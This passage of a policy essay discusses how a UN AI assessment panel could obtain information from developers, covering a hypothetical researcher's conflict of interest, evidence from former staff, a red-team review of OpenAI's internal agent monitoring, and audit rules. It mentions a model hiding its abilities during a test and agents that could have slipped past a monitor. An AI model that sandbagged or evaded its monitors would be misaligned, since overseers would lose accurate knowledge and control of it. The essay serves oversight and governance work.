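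If the panel reported a severe risk and the share price fell by a fifth, Ines's grant would lose 400,000 dollars in value. If she revealed the test and the company dismissed her, she would lose the unvested million dollars and her salary. Her shares therefore give her a stronger reason to keep the test secret than to argue for a mild report. Co-chairs who considered only the report's effect on the share price would underestimate her conflict of interest.

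Under the UN rules, she would probably have to sell her financial interest or step aside. She can't sell shares she hasn't received, and the shares she owns may be hard to sell if the company is private. She would have to step aside unless she gave up the grant.

Under the ozone rules, Ines would declare her job and the shares she owns. She might argue that her unvested shares are only a possible future interest, which the guidelines exclude. A reasonable person would probably disagree, because she already has a contract that promises them. But she could give her job as "safety researcher", declare no withheld information, and listen while her colleagues agreed on the true but badly misleading statement that no developer had reported a model hiding its abilities.

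The panel should keep her out of both the drafting and the decision, but question her about how such tests work and what makes them fail. She can answer much of this from published research. At the start of each assessment, the panel should also ask every developer whether any of its models, released or not, has hidden an ability during a test. A named executive should sign the answer, and the panel should publish the names of companies that refuse to answer.

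The company, rather than Ines, would then have to decide what to disclose. The question must routinely go to everyone, because a special request after her appearance would point to her as the source.

The UN AI panel has no power to compel an answer, so Ines's employer could still refuse. It could also define "hidden" so narrowly that it could answer no. A false answer would carry some risk for the executive who signed it, since other employees would know the truth and might leave. That risk would give the panel more assurance than Ines's silence, but much less than a legal duty would.

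### Knowledge without a vote

The ozone rules already let outsiders and recused members speak but not vote. An AI panel could build on this in several ways, each giving it different information.

In a hearing, members can follow up on an evasive answer and may discover a problem they hadn't known to ask about. A public hearing lets outsiders check the answers, but a company will probably send a careful executive with a lawyer. Engineers may speak more freely in private if their managers aren't in the room.

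Written evidence is easier to compare because the panel can ask every developer to report the same tests in the same form. The panel can also return to the answers if a later incident contradicts them. But a company may answer only what the panel asked, so it would help to have someone who has worked at a developer write the questions.

A company could lend an engineer to the panel's staff for several months. The engineer would know which records a developer keeps and what its technical terms mean. They would also return to the company afterwards, and might take a competitor's secrets with them. The engineer could help write questions and explain their own company's answers, but shouldn't read rivals' confidential evidence or draft conclusions.

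Former staff's knowledge of particular models soon goes out of date, but their knowledge of how a company makes decisions, including who can delay a release and where staff record failed tests, should last longer. They can therefore give good advice on what to ask a company for, even when they can't answer the assessors' questions themselves.

Outside evaluators can examine a company's systems directly if the company gives them access. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test the system that monitors its internal AI agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they had access to OpenAI's codebase, internal documentation and the monitor's prompts and configuration. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They could therefore check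 the engineers' description of the system against the code, which a panel that only held hearings could not have done.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that OpenAI set limits on the evaluators, who had an escort on site and worked on company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI also redacted some details before publication. These precautions are understandable, since the company has valuable secrets and publishing a method for evading the monitor could be dangerous. Still, an escort might discourage an employee from telling an evaluator something awkward.

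The evaluators wrote a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. An assessment panel would normally see only the public account. The panel would learn more if future access agreements let evaluators share the full report in confidence with a few of its members.

The review was also limited to the monitoring system as it existed on or before 21 July, and did not assess changes that OpenAI was already making. Rein and Kaufman published their account three months later, on 22 October. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it used in production, but they had not verified this. A panel that relied on the review would therefore need a second visit to check whether the fixes worked.

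David Rein of METR had spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring earlier that year. Anthropic also gave substantial access to its internal systems, and its staff answered questions and commented throughout, according to METR (2026). An evaluator who has worked inside two rival developers can notice when one lacks a safeguard that the other runs easily. User firms gave the ozone committees a similar comparison. But evaluators who need to be invited back may hesitate to offend the developer, even if they take no money from it.

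### Who hires the auditor?

Audits could make outside access more regular. The White House accord asks companies that train frontier models to have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

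In December the six signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. The agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could hire an auditor on time and still have no completed audit a year later.

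Illinois has gone further with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires frontier-model developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars to commission an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary pilot | Voluntary promise | Legal duty |
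| What outsiders examine | Monitoring of internal AI agents | Whether internal controls work | Compliance with the Act, including internal controls |
| Who receives the findings | OpenAI; the public sees a redacted account | The board committee | State officials; the public sees a summary and a redacted report |
| Timing | Three weeks, published ten weeks later | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, no date for finishing | Every year, published within 30 days of the developer receiving it |

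The Illinois auditor must have appropriate expertise and none of the specified conflicts of interest, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Latham & Watkins, another law firm, says an auditor may not have a financial interest in the result or receive pay that depends on it. This is stricter than the ozone rules. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

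*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column in CPA Practice Advisor, objects that the law describes a profession that doesn't yet exist. Many people with the right experience have probably worked for a developer, and some may still own its shares. They could sell the shares before becoming auditors, but the state might still have to choose between an experienced auditor with friends at the company and an independent one who doesn't know where to look for problems.

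The Illinois law gives auditors a right to the material they reasonably need, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which is a clear advantage over evaluators who depend on an invitation. Companies may still argue about what is reasonable, especially as the law firm Cooley warns its clients that audit findings could become evidence in a lawsuit and advises them to review the role of legal privilege.

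An audit also has a narrower scope than a panel's assessment would. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which lets the developer define its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company might therefore fail for missing its own strict threshold while one with a lax threshold passes. The panel would have to compare the thresholds. It could start with the safety frameworks and redacted audit reports that developers must publish, and ask the companies or the state for the redacted passages.
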